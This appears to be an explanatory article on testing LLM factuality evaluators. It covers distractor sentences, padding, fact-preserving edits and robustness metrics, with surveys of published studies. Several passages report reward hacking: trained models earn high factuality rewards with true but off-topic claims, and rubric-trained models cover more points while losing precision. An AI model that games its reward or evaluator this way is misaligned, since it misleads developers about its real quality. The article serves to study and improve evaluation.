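# Testing LLM factuality evaluators with irrelevant content and longer answers

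## Factuality evaluators and the two tests

A factuality evaluator is an automatic system that scores whether a text is true, or whether a given source supports it. Developers use these evaluators to rank language models and to train them. In training, a model writes several answers to a question, the evaluator scores each one, and the model is adjusted to write more answers like those that scored well. Most evaluators are now built on language models themselves, and their scores may depend on features of an answer other than its facts, such as its length.

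Two tests check whether an evaluator's verdict depends only on the relevant facts. One adds a distractor, a sentence that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. The other adds padding, which makes the answer longer without adding any facts. Neither changes the relevant facts, so the verdict on them should stay the same. For example, if the question is "Who discovered penicillin, and when?" and the answer is "Alexander Fleming, in 1928," then adding a sentence about Fleming's origins or rewording the answer at greater length doesn't make it more or less correct.

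### Why models do the checking

A program that compares strings could mark the penicillin answer, but it would reject "Fleming discovered it in 1928" if the stored answer read "Alexander Fleming, 1928". According to *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a factuality benchmark for high-risk domains, early work on simple question answering relied on exact matching or human annotators, and the resulting benchmarks were often inflexible or impossible to reproduce. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do not help much with open-ended questions either.

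People can grade answers for factuality, but they are slow and expensive, and there are many answers to grade. SimpleQA, a benchmark from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short factual questions, and each new model produces a new set of answers to grade. Training requires far more grading. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used factuality scores as a live training signal. Even an automatic checker was too slow for this at about two minutes per answer, and they had to reduce the time to under five seconds.

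### Three kinds of evaluator

A judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict, a score or a preference. A **whole-answer judge** reads the complete answer at once and returns one verdict. It may score a single answer, or it may compare two and pick the better one or declare a tie. In either case, the prompt can include a reference answer. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Padding might therefore leave an answer's score unchanged but still change the result of a comparison.

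When a judge grades an answer about who discovered penicillin, it only has to compare two pieces of text if the prompt includes the reference answer, "Alexander Fleming, 1928". Without the reference, the judge has to supply the fact itself, and a confident wrong answer can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 misjudge an elementary maths answer although it could solve the problem when asked separately. The SimpleQA grader is given the reference and sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the grader on two, though they did not study the grader formally.

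A **consistency checker** scores how well a source document supports a text, often a summary. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) describes the main designs. Some use textual entailment, where a model scores whether the text follows from the document. Others use question answering. One model picks a detail from the summary and writes a question whose answer is that detail. Another model answers the question from the document alone, and the score depends on how closely the two answers match. For the penicillin answer, such a checker might generate the question "In what year did Fleming discover penicillin?", get 1928 from an encyclopedia article, and record a match.

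A prompted language model can do the same work, which makes it a whole-answer judge with a source document in place of the reference answer. Fu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 rate summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the ratings hardly tracked human ones, but those models are long out of date. Newer judges still find the task hard. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, use Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to decide whether long responses stick to a document. On 320 held-out responses the two judges matched human raters 76% and 72% of the time. Since the raters had passed nearly four in five of those responses, a judge that passed everything would have matched them slightly more often. (Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives the rarer, unsupported responses equal weight, and on that measure these two came out best.)

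In **claim-by-claim scoring**, a language model extracts short claims from the answer, a search engine or other retriever supplies evidence, and a model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. These results are combined into a score, commonly factual precision, which is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. The penicillin answer yields two claims, that Fleming discovered penicillin and that the discovery came in 1928. The extra steps are for long answers, because Chen and colleagues consider even the best models unreliable at judging the factuality of a long answer directly.

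In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compare three systems that extract claims differently. FActScore extracts "atomic" facts, using a method specific to biographies. SAFE also works on other subjects, and adds steps to resolve vague references (so that "he" becomes "Fleming") and check whether each claim is relevant. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. Its developers thought SAFE's relevance check threw out too many verifiable claims, and VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant to the question. In all such systems, "supported" means that the search found supporting evidence. As Amatya and colleagues note, a true claim for which the search finds nothing gets the same label as a false one.

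### Four versions of one answer

| Version | Text | Sound verdict on who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alexander Fleming, in 1928. | Correct |
| With a distractor | Alexander Fleming, in 1928. Fleming came from Scotland. | Correct |
| Padded | The person who discovered penicillin was Alexander Fleming, and the year of the discovery was 1928. In other words, it was in 1928 that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. | Correct |
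| False | Alexander Fleming, in 1938. | Incorrect |

The distractor and the padding are fact-preserving edits, meaning they leave every claim that matters to the verdict unchanged. A sound judge that scores correctness gives the first three versions the same score, and if it compares the original with the padded version on correctness alone, it returns a tie. A sound claim-by-claim system extracts the same two claims from the original and padded versions, and those two plus one more supported claim from the version with the distractor.

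The 1938 version is a fact-changing control. An evaluator that called every answer correct would pass the other two tests perfectly, so the control checks whether the evaluator also marks wrong answers as incorrect. It changes one digit and keeps the length the same, so only the error can explain a lower score.

SimpleQA's grading rules are consistent with the table on the true distractor. Wei and colleagues count an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. One of their examples of a correct answer names the footballer and adds the minutes in which he scored, which the question did not ask for.

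The verdict is less clear if the distractor is false. Suppose the added sentence is "Fleming came from Wales." The answer is still correct under the SimpleQA definition, since nothing in it contradicts the reference. It is incorrect under the grader prompt in *Cortex* (2026), also written for SimpleQA questions, which fails any answer that "adds a false claim". It is correct under the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), where an answer passes if it matches, implies or covers the right one, and the grader should ignore any explanation around it. None of these rules is wrong, but a verdict that changes when a false distractor is added can't be interpreted without knowing which rule was used. Cheng and colleagues give a real case from their questions about images, in which a description of a mural covered all four essential facts on the checklist but failed because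 it said the artist's signature was white when it was black.

### What an edit leaves alone

True distractors raise the same complication, because "good answer" covers several properties and an edit can change one of them without changing another.

Whether a claim is true and whether a source supports it are separate questions. Suppose a consistency checker has an article on the discovery that doesn't mention Scotland. "Fleming came from Scotland" is then true but unsupported, and the checker is right to lower the answer's score. In the grounding part of the FACTS suite, one unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole response. If the article misprints the date as 1938, it fully supports the false version of the answer. Cheng and colleagues use separate benchmarks for the two questions, one testing world knowledge without a document and the other testing fidelity to a document. A fair distractor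 for a consistency checker therefore has to be either a claim the document supports or a sentence that makes no claim.

Relevance is whether the content addresses the question, and a distractor lowers it by design. An evaluator that penalises the Scotland sentence may be scoring relevance, which is a fault only if its score is meant to measure correctness.

Completeness is whether the answer contains everything the question asked for. Neither edit changes it, but it can complicate judgments of truth. The answer "Alexander Fleming", without the requested year, contains no error, yet it counts as not attempted under the SimpleQA definitions and as incorrect under the prompt in *Cortex*. A response can also be so vague that it contains nothing to get wrong. One example in Cheng and colleagues is a summary of a report on renewable energy that says only that wind power is renewable and clean but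 has some challenges. They have judges disqualify such responses, because otherwise an evasive response could easily get a high factuality score.

General quality includes all of this along with readability, tone and concision, so padding affects it. Most readers would think the padded penicillin answer is worse than the original, and a quality judge should score it lower. Scoring it higher would be a questionable preference, but not an error about Fleming. This distinction matters because much of the published work on long answers measures preference.

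Some evaluations try to separate the properties by telling the judge what to ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that excludes factual accuracy when scoring fluency, and another that excludes length and ordinary factual errors when comparing relevance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about British government information, reports verbosity separately, as the number of claims in the model's answer minus the number in the reference answer. A separate count is safe enough, but an instruction works only if the judge follows it, which needs testing.

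### Why these two edits

Other edits, such as typing errors and synonyms, also leave the facts unchanged. Distractors and padding are useful tests because good answers are often longer and contain more fluent detail, since someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it. An evaluator that learns this association from its training data can do well on ordinary answers while partly measuring the amount of detail, so its accuracy on those answers would not reveal the problem. Distractors and padding break the association by adding words or detail without adding any truth relevant to the question.

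The association can also run in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues observe that more factual answers tend to be shorter, because removing false statements shortens them. When they trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they had to match the lengths within each pair, or the model would learn to write much shorter answers. Verbosity sensitivity, a change in a factuality verdict caused by padding, can therefore make the verdict worse as well as better.

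An evaluator's flaws matter more when its scores are used to train a model. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it was nearly useless. Chen and colleagues added a relevance term to the reward to prevent such answers, but when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method with a much smaller training budget, the reward still rose with the number of true, off-topic claims.

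A more accurate checker does not necessarily fix this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that train against a list of desirable points. If the list leaves out factual precision, relevance and conciseness, a model can gain by covering more of the points while getting worse in those three respects, even when the checker applies the list correctly. A milder form of the same problem can affect rankings without any training, because an evaluator that gives credit for length moves the wordier model up.

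### Where the tests come from

The distractor test comes from research on models that solve problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school maths problems and checked by hand that the solution stayed the same. One problem asks for Jessica's age and gives her age relative to Claire's; the added sentence is about Claire's father twenty years ago. They produced 58,052 variants by changing the topic of the sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers, and the accuracy of the models available at the time fell sharply. They cite earlier work by Jia and Liang (2017), who misled question-answering systems by adding sentences.

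Later work suggests that "irrelevant" is too broad a category. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) separates related, irrelevant and random context, and finds that related context can help. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, it favoured "love" and "football". It favoured "Spanish" once a sentence about people in Russia speaking Russian was added. A distractor about Fleming may therefore affect a judge quite differently from one about Mount Everest.

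The length test comes from research on LLM judges of general quality. Zheng and colleagues defined verbosity bias as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear, less good or less accurate than shorter ones. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it rated the lengthened answer as better. The judges were choosing the better response overall, so they could fail without making any mistake about the facts. The experiment therefore does not show whether the same edit would change a judge's verdict on factual accuracy.

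## How the tests are built and scored

A test of factual verdicts starts with answers already known to be true or false. The tester edits them without changing the relevant facts and runs the same evaluator on both versions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "attack-and-detect". If a verdict changes, the evaluator may have reacted to the edit. But the edit may also have changed more than the tester intended, or the verdict might have changed on a second run without the edit. Most of the work in building a test is ruling out these two possibilities.

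### Choosing the answers

The labels must come from a source other than the evaluator. Ye and colleagues tested verbosity on 500 questions with known answers, 300 in mathematics and 200 in science. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses ten-option questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, where a judge is correct if it picks the right option. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two responses people preferred. If the same edit flips a verdict on those items, it has changed a judgment of general quality rather than correctness.

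The sample needs both true and false answers. If padding makes an evaluator more lenient, a sample of only true answers will hide the change, because the evaluator was already accepting most of them. A sample of only false answers will similarly hide the change if padding makes the evaluator stricter.

Several studies edit only the worse answer in each pair. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) lengthened only the rejected responses in the part of RewardBench where verdicts can be verified. RewardBench is a benchmark of paired better and worse responses. Zhang and colleagues edited whichever response the judge ranked lower. Editing only the worse answer can show whether padding sways a judge toward it, but not whether the judge marks down longer answers.

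False answers can be real mistakes by models or true answers that a tester has altered. Altered answers are easier to control, but they may not resemble real mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people wrote the errors in BUMP, a set of summaries with one planted error each, because models' errors were found to be systematically different.

### Adding a distractor

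The simplest distractor is text unrelated to the question. Jayarao and colleagues used a few sentences about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, and Zhang and colleagues used a short paragraph about an assistant who loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce. Such text is obviously irrelevant, so no one has to check whether it bears on the question. But ordinary answers don't contain such sentences, so the result may not apply to the digressions that models actually write.

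Where the distractor sentence goes also affects what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues append theirs to the losing answer. Jayarao and colleagues put theirs in the judge's prompt, after the marker that closes the second answer, and Ye and colleagues class their distraction test as an edit to the instructions. Those last two designs leave the answers unchanged and test whether the judge ignores stray text in its prompt. To test how an evaluator handles a rambling answer, the distractor has to be inside the answer.

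A true sentence on the same topic, such as "Fleming came from Scotland", is closer to what models write, but it may turn out to be relevant. "Fleming shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin in 1945" looks like an aside, yet it is evidence that Fleming is the right answer, so it is reasonable for an evaluator to become more confident after reading it. A tester can screen for this by asking whether someone who didn't know the right answer could use the sentence to judge the answer given. The tester also has to confirm that the sentence is true.

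If a test uses a false distractor, such as "Fleming came from Wales", the grading rule must state beforehand whether a false aside makes the answer incorrect. The distractor also must not contradict the answer. For example, "Fleming died in 1920" contradicts an answer that says he made a discovery in 1928. If the evaluator can't identify the distractor as false, the edit works like a true distractor. The tester can check this by first asking the evaluator about the sentence on its own.

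### Adding padding

Several studies generate padding with the same prompt, which appears in full in Jayarao et al. and Zhang et al. and in part in Ye et al. A model receives the original answer and instructions to lengthen it with sentences and phrases that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". The model must keep the factual content and style consistent with the original, and must not add new information, answer any other question or explain how it expanded the text.

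These instructions are hard to follow together. The easiest way to write something relevant about Fleming is to mention another fact about him. For example, a model might write "At St Mary's Hospital in London, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." The hospital is a new claim, even though it looks like padding. A rewriting model can also weaken a claim, for example by adding "it is generally believed that", or drop a detail while rearranging the sentence.

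Lengthening a false answer carries a further risk, because the model may correct it. If the model expands "Alexander Fleming, in 1938" and writes 1928, the longer answer is true and the evaluator is right to change its verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) guards against this with rewriting prompts that instruct the model to leave incorrect information incorrect and not to change any figures.

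One of those prompts produces an edit that Tripathi and colleagues call prolixity. The prompt specifies dense language and advanced vocabulary, as if one expert were writing for another, but not redundancy, so the edit differs from padding. A judge that favours the result may be responding to the apparent expertise rather than the length.

Repeating a sentence word for word requires no rewriting model, so no new fact can get in, but the repetition is obvious. Ye and colleagues require an edit to preserve correctness and still change the response noticeably, since a trivial edit would not expose a bias. An evaluator might ignore a duplicated sentence and still be swayed by three fluent paraphrases of it. In claim-by-claim scoring, repetition also shows whether the system counts the same claim twice.

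The last recipe adds phrases with no content. Gharsallah and colleagues give the example "the document discusses", from work by Ramprasad and Wallace (2025) on automatic factuality metrics. Such phrases are easy to add, but some contain small claims. "The document discusses this at length" is false if the document mentions it once. An evaluator might also respond to the assurance in "This answer has been carefully verified". A phrase is safe if the tester could attach it to any answer in the sample, true or false, without adding a false claim.

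### Checking that the facts survived

The most direct check is to have someone read the two versions side by side and look for any claim that appears in only one. Shi and colleagues could check their distractors by hand because they started from only 100 problems. The person checking should not see the evaluator's verdicts, because they might be tempted to find fault with edits that made the evaluator look unreliable by changing its verdict, and to accept the others.

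For larger samples, an entailment model can check every item. The original answer should entail the padded version, so that the padding adds no claims, and the padded version should entail the original, so that nothing is lost. The sentence about St Mary's Hospital fails the first check because "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" doesn't imply a hospital. Only the second check applies to distractors, since they add a claim by design. Very short answers have to be written out as full sentences first, because "in 1928" means little without its question.

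Counting claims is another way to check a rewritten answer. A model extracts the claims from the original and rewritten answers, and the tester merges duplicates. Padding should leave the number of distinct claims unchanged, and a one-claim distractor should raise it by one. The tester should also compare the claims themselves, because the count stays the same if the rewriting model drops one fact and adds another.

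Both automatic checks are weakened by using the same kind of model as the evaluators in the test. Gharsallah and colleagues report, again citing Ramprasad and Wallace, that content-free sentences can inflate the scores of specialised entailment classifiers, so a padded answer could pass the check for the same reason that the evaluator scores it too highly. It is reasonable to run the automatic checks on everything, using a different model from the evaluator, and then have people read every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives an estimate of how many bad edits the checks missed.

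### Running the evaluator

The evaluator should be the same model with the same prompt and settings for both versions. Even then, its verdicts may vary from run to run, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7, which leaves considerable randomness, then ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. Averaging makes the figures steadier, but they still include verdicts that changed by chance.

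Tripathi and colleagues avoid most of this randomness by reading the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, they record 4.6. This also picks up shifts too small to change the most likely score. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which is partly why they used only open models as judges.

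When judges compare two answers, they often favour one because of its position, so Jayarao and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues run each pair in both orders. The tester can compare the original answer with its edited version, in which case the judge should find them equally correct and must be able to declare a tie. Alternatively, the tester can compare each version with the same rival answer, and the edit should not change whether the rival wins. Comparing answers can give very different results from scoring them separately. Tripathi and colleagues found that style edits flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores, although their judges were assessing general quality.

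### Measuring the change

Tripathi and colleagues define the failure that these tests look for, which they call distracted evaluation. Let x be the question and y the answer. Let p be the criterion that the evaluator has instructions to apply, and f a feature that has no bearing on p. Adding f to y gives y_f, and R is the evaluator's rating or ranking. The evaluation is distracted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{where} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

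In the penicillin example, x is "Who discovered penicillin, and when?", y is "Alexander Fleming, in 1928", p is factual correctness and f is the sentence about Scotland. The condition on the right means the edit has not changed how well the answer meets the criterion. It holds here because both versions are equally correct. It would fail if p were general quality, since adding f makes the answer slightly worse.

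In the experiment where Tripathi and colleagues could verify the condition, the criterion was whether a response followed formatting instructions, which a program can check by matching strings. They did not test factual correctness, but suggest it as an extension. No such program exists for factuality, so the checks on the edits are needed.

The definition covers one answer at a time. To summarise a whole sample, Wang and colleagues use the robustness rate, the share of items on which the verdict stays the same. If v is the verdict on the original, v̂ the verdict on the edited version and D the set of items, then

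$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_i \mathbf{1}(v_i = \hat{v}_i).$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The robustness rate doesn't depend on the labels, so a change from wrong to right lowers it as much as a change from right to wrong.

The change in accuracy, which does use the labels, is the share of correct verdicts after the edit minus the share before. It can hide changes, because verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong. In one test, Wang and colleagues edited multiple-choice maths questions by adding a false statement that most people favoured a particular wrong answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-70b, a reasoning model, was 37% both with and without the statement, but its robustness rate was only 0.48, meaning that more than half of its verdicts had changed.

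The signed score shift is the average of the new score minus the old one:

$$\text{Shift} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_i (\hat{s}_i - s_i).$$

A positive shift means the edit raised scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tester can count "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so the shift is the change in the share of answers accepted. The tester should calculate it separately for true and false answers, because raising the score of a true answer may do no harm, but doing so for a false one moves the evaluator toward a mistake.

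### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 answers, 50 true and 50 false. The evaluator accepts 45 of the true ones and wrongly accepts 10 of the false ones, so its accuracy is 85%. The tester runs it again on exactly the same answers, and 8 verdicts flip. The tester then pads all the answers, confirms that the facts survived, and runs the evaluator once more. This time 12 verdicts differ from the first run. (These numbers are invented.)

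| | Plain rerun | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| False answers newly accepted | 2 | 9 |
| False answers newly rejected | 2 | 1 |
| True answers newly accepted | 2 | 1 |
| True answers newly rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Total flips | 8 | 12 |
| Robustness rate | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy (85% on first run) | 85% | 77% |
| Shift in acceptance of true answers | 0 | 0 |
| Shift in acceptance of false answers | 0 | +16 points |

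A robustness rate of 0.88 means that 12% of the verdicts changed after padding was added. The rerun rate is 0.92, so about 8% would have changed even if padding had no effect. The difference is four flips in 100 answers, which could easily be chance.

The direction of the flips is more informative. When the evaluator judges the same unedited answers twice, random flips should go each way about equally often, because either run could have come first. After padding, 10 verdicts on false answers flipped, 9 of them from rejection to acceptance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The flips raised the number of false answers accepted from 10 to 18 out of 50.

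Padding may have prevented some random flips as well as causing new ones, so subtracting the 8 flips from the 12 doesn't show that padding affected only four answers. The table is consistent with both effects, since every kind of flip except one became rarer. The rerun provides a baseline for the robustness rate, but it doesn't identify which flips were random.

Random changes in a judge's verdicts no longer cancel out if the tester uses the first verdict to choose which answers to edit. If the tester always edits the response that lost, any change of winner favours the edited response. If 8% of a judge's verdicts change when the same pairs are rerun unedited, an edit with no effect would still appear to reverse the verdict on about 8% of pairs. This design needs a rerun of the unedited pairs for comparison, unless the verdicts come from fixed probabilities, as in Tripathi and colleagues'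 version.

### Why an unchanged verdict is not enough

An evaluator that labels every answer true would be right on only half of the 100 answers above, yet its robustness rate would be 1, and its accuracy and average score would never change.

Milder versions of this are plausible. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, who deliberately damaged answers in 2,400 examples and found that LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. The study tested four abilities, including factual accuracy, so the figure is not specific to factual errors. Still, a judge that misses a real error is also likely to ignore a harmless sentence about Scotland, so its robustness rate will look better.

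As a fact-changing control in the worked example, the tester could change one essential fact in each of the 45 true answers that the evaluator accepted. A sound evaluator would reject all 45. If the evaluator being tested rejected only 20, its robustness to padding would be much less impressive. An evaluator can also fail by rejecting correct answers. Exact string matching correctly rejects the answer with 1938 in it, but also rejects the padded answer with the correct date.

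### The answer-perturbation study

Gharsallah and colleagues built a graded version of the control, with five answers to each question. A0 is a paraphrase of the reference answer, and A1 to A4 contain more and more errors. An evaluator that tracks factual correctness should rank the answers in order, from A0 with the highest score to A4 with the lowest.

A language model writes the paraphrase, and a parser then marks the phrases that contain facts, such as dates, places and quantities. The parser skips the grammatical subject of each sentence, because changing it could ruin the answer. The pipeline also removes any phrase that shares a significant word with the question. A model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a set share from the top (for example, 80%) and divides them into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts.

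A model then replaces the facts in one group with plausible but wrong ones, such as the wrong country, to make A1. It changes a second group to make A2, and so on, so each answer keeps the errors of the one before. In the example about American independence, the Declaration's date changes from July 4 to August 5 in A1, and its year from 1776 to 1781 in A2. By A4, the colonies are declared free of Spanish rather than British rule.

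To check the edits, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write a second set of answers for 20 questions. For each intended level of error, two evaluators saw the expert's version and the pipeline's side by side, without knowing which was which. They could choose the one that fitted the level better, accept both or reject both. About 85% of the 100 comparisons were ties. On the 80 comparisons that involved errors, the two evaluators preferred opposite versions only twice. However, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so this is fairly weak evidence that the pipeline's edits are as good as an expert's.

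The main experiment scored 500 answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. Six open models judged each answer as a whole, scoring it from 1 to 5 with the reference answer in the prompt. The other methods split text into claims. One was the factual correctness metric in RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer. The metric splits both the answer and the reference into claims, then combines the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the text and a small entailment model checks the claims.

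They measured how closely the scores followed the five levels. A Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in a straight line as errors increased. Kendall's tau depends only on the order, so a value of −1 would mean that more errors always brought a lower score.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six whole-answer judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
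| Open model plus entailment model (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

The claim-based methods did better on both measures. The choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference, because Llama 3.3 70B did better as the claim splitter in the cheaper variant (−0.83 and −0.94) than as a judge (−0.74 and −0.86). Prometheus 2, a small model trained to grade answers against a rubric, was the weakest judge by Kendall's tau. Its scores changed little from level to level, and it often marked correct answers down.

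The design favours claim-based scoring to some extent. The pipeline spreads the errors fairly evenly over the levels, so each level roughly corresponds to a share of altered facts, which is close to what RAGAS calculates. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, and Gharsallah and colleagues note that about 20% of the facts survive in A4. A whole-answer judge might reasonably weigh some facts more heavily than others. In the independence example, the question is who the United States won its independence from, and the answer stays "British" until A4. A judge that scored only the answer to that question would be right to pass A0 to A3, where the errors are in effect false distractors.

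Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits leave the core of an answer untouched, as with a question about who breaks a tie in the US Senate. Other edits made an answer contradict itself. The researchers don't know how common either problem is. The results are somewhat dated, since the experiments are unchanged from *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same group.

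Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures only whether evaluators notice real errors. They note that a metric can track errors accurately and still be manipulated by edits that don't change the facts, so "a full characterization of an evaluation metric requires both tests". They propose adding such edits to their pipeline next.

The two kinds of edit can also go into the same answer. Tripathi and colleagues did this with formatting instructions. They left a response that followed all the instructions as it was, made others that broke one, two or three of them, and rewrote only the faulty ones in a more assertive tone. The evaluator fails if it prefers a faulty response to the good one:

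$$R(y_{\text{high}} \mid x, p) < R(y_{\text{low}+f} \mid x, p).$$

The factual equivalent would compare "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" with a padded answer that gives the year as 1938. This is worth testing separately because an evaluator could accept the true answer at either length and reject the short false answer, but accept the false answer once it is padded.

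## Irrelevant sentences in the answer or the evidence

Irrelevant text can appear in the answer or the prompt around it, like a remark about Scotland next to "Alexander Fleming, in 1928". It can also appear in the evidence, if a search that finds an article on penicillin also returns articles on bridges and opera. Many of the published tests add it to the answer or prompt and ask the judge which of two responses is better, rather than whether an answer is true. A stray sentence can have large effects on those comparisons. The measured effects are much smaller on questions with a right answer, and irrelevant documents do little harm as long as the right source is also present.

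### A system that likes oranges and apples

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), Koo, Lee and colleagues tested judges with irrelevant sentences, an idea they took from Shi and colleagues' maths problems. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models answer 50 questions and then judge one another's answers in pairs, with the answers labelled by names such as System Star and System Square. For the distraction test, they added a sentence such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" to the judge's instructions. The judges compared the responses for coherence, which covered both correctness and how well the response fitted the instruction, so the results reflect general quality rather than correctness alone.

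Koo and colleagues counted a judge as distracted if it preferred the system named in the added sentence. They ran each pair in both orders and calculated that random choices would give a distraction rate of about 25%. Three open models with 12 to 13 billion parameters (Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant) had rates between 78% and 82%. The rate was 54% for InstructGPT, 6% for ChatGPT and 0% for GPT-4. Human judges were also distracted, at a rate of 35%. All of these models are long out of date.

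GPT-4's score of 0% is a strange result for a judge that ignores the irrelevant sentence. If the sentence names the better response about as often as the worse one, such a judge should still prefer the named system in many pairs because its response is better. GPT-4 never did, which suggests that it may have avoided whichever system the sentence mentioned. Koo and colleagues interpret ChatGPT's low score as robustness, but a measure that only detects a preference for the named system would miss this kind of avoidance.

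### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Two years later, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test that could detect changes in either direction. They asked whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are harder to distract. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and DeepSeek-R1-70b with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. GPT-4o was the fifth judge.

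The judges worked on eight sets of 100 items each. Four sets contain pairs of responses with the preferred one labelled: Emerton-DPO (varied tasks), Orca-DPO (academic questions), Py-DPO (programming) and Truthy-DPO (pairs evaluated for factual accuracy). The other four contain ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology.

In the printed example, the distractor "Answer B will go hiking this weekend" comes right after the question. Wang and colleagues ran each set twice, once with a distractor about the right answer and once with one about a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of items on which the judge chose the right or preferred answer.

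| Set | Five judges, no distractor | Right answer named | Wrong answer named | DeepSeek-R1, no distractor | Right answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 75 | 57 | 84 | 68 | 56 | 82 |
| Orca-DPO | 75 | 66 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 77 |
| Py-DPO | 76 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Truthy-DPO | 63 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 60 | 66 |
| Maths | 59 | 58 | 60 | 97 | 97 | 94 |
| Chemistry | 49 | 50 | 47 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
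| History | 67 | 64 | 65 | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| Psychology | 79 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 79 |

On all four preference sets, average accuracy fell when the sentence about hiking named the preferred answer and rose when it named the other one, so on average the judges moved away from the named answer. The rise is as much a failure as the fall, because the sentence gave the judges no reason to change their choices. The rise would also have counted as robustness in CoBBLEr.

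Individual verdicts could go the other way. Wang and colleagues print an excerpt from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about where a pear was at the start of a story. The model's input included a sentence saying that Answer A would go hiking. The model described the sentence as unrelated and possibly a typo, and eventually chose Answer A, which the dataset labels as the wrong choice. Both answers correctly said that the pear was in the red suitcase, so choosing Answer A was not a factual mistake.

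Reasoning seems to have helped. When the sentence named the preferred answer on Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 points and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 12. Llama 3.3 lost 20 and its reasoning counterpart lost 4.

Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's result on Emerton-DPO fell by 18%, while its results on the factual sets varied by no more than 4%. The 18% is relative to the starting value (a drop from 68% to 56%), but the 4% is in percentage points. Measured in points, the drop on Emerton-DPO is 12, compared with at most 4 on the factual sets, which is still a substantial difference.

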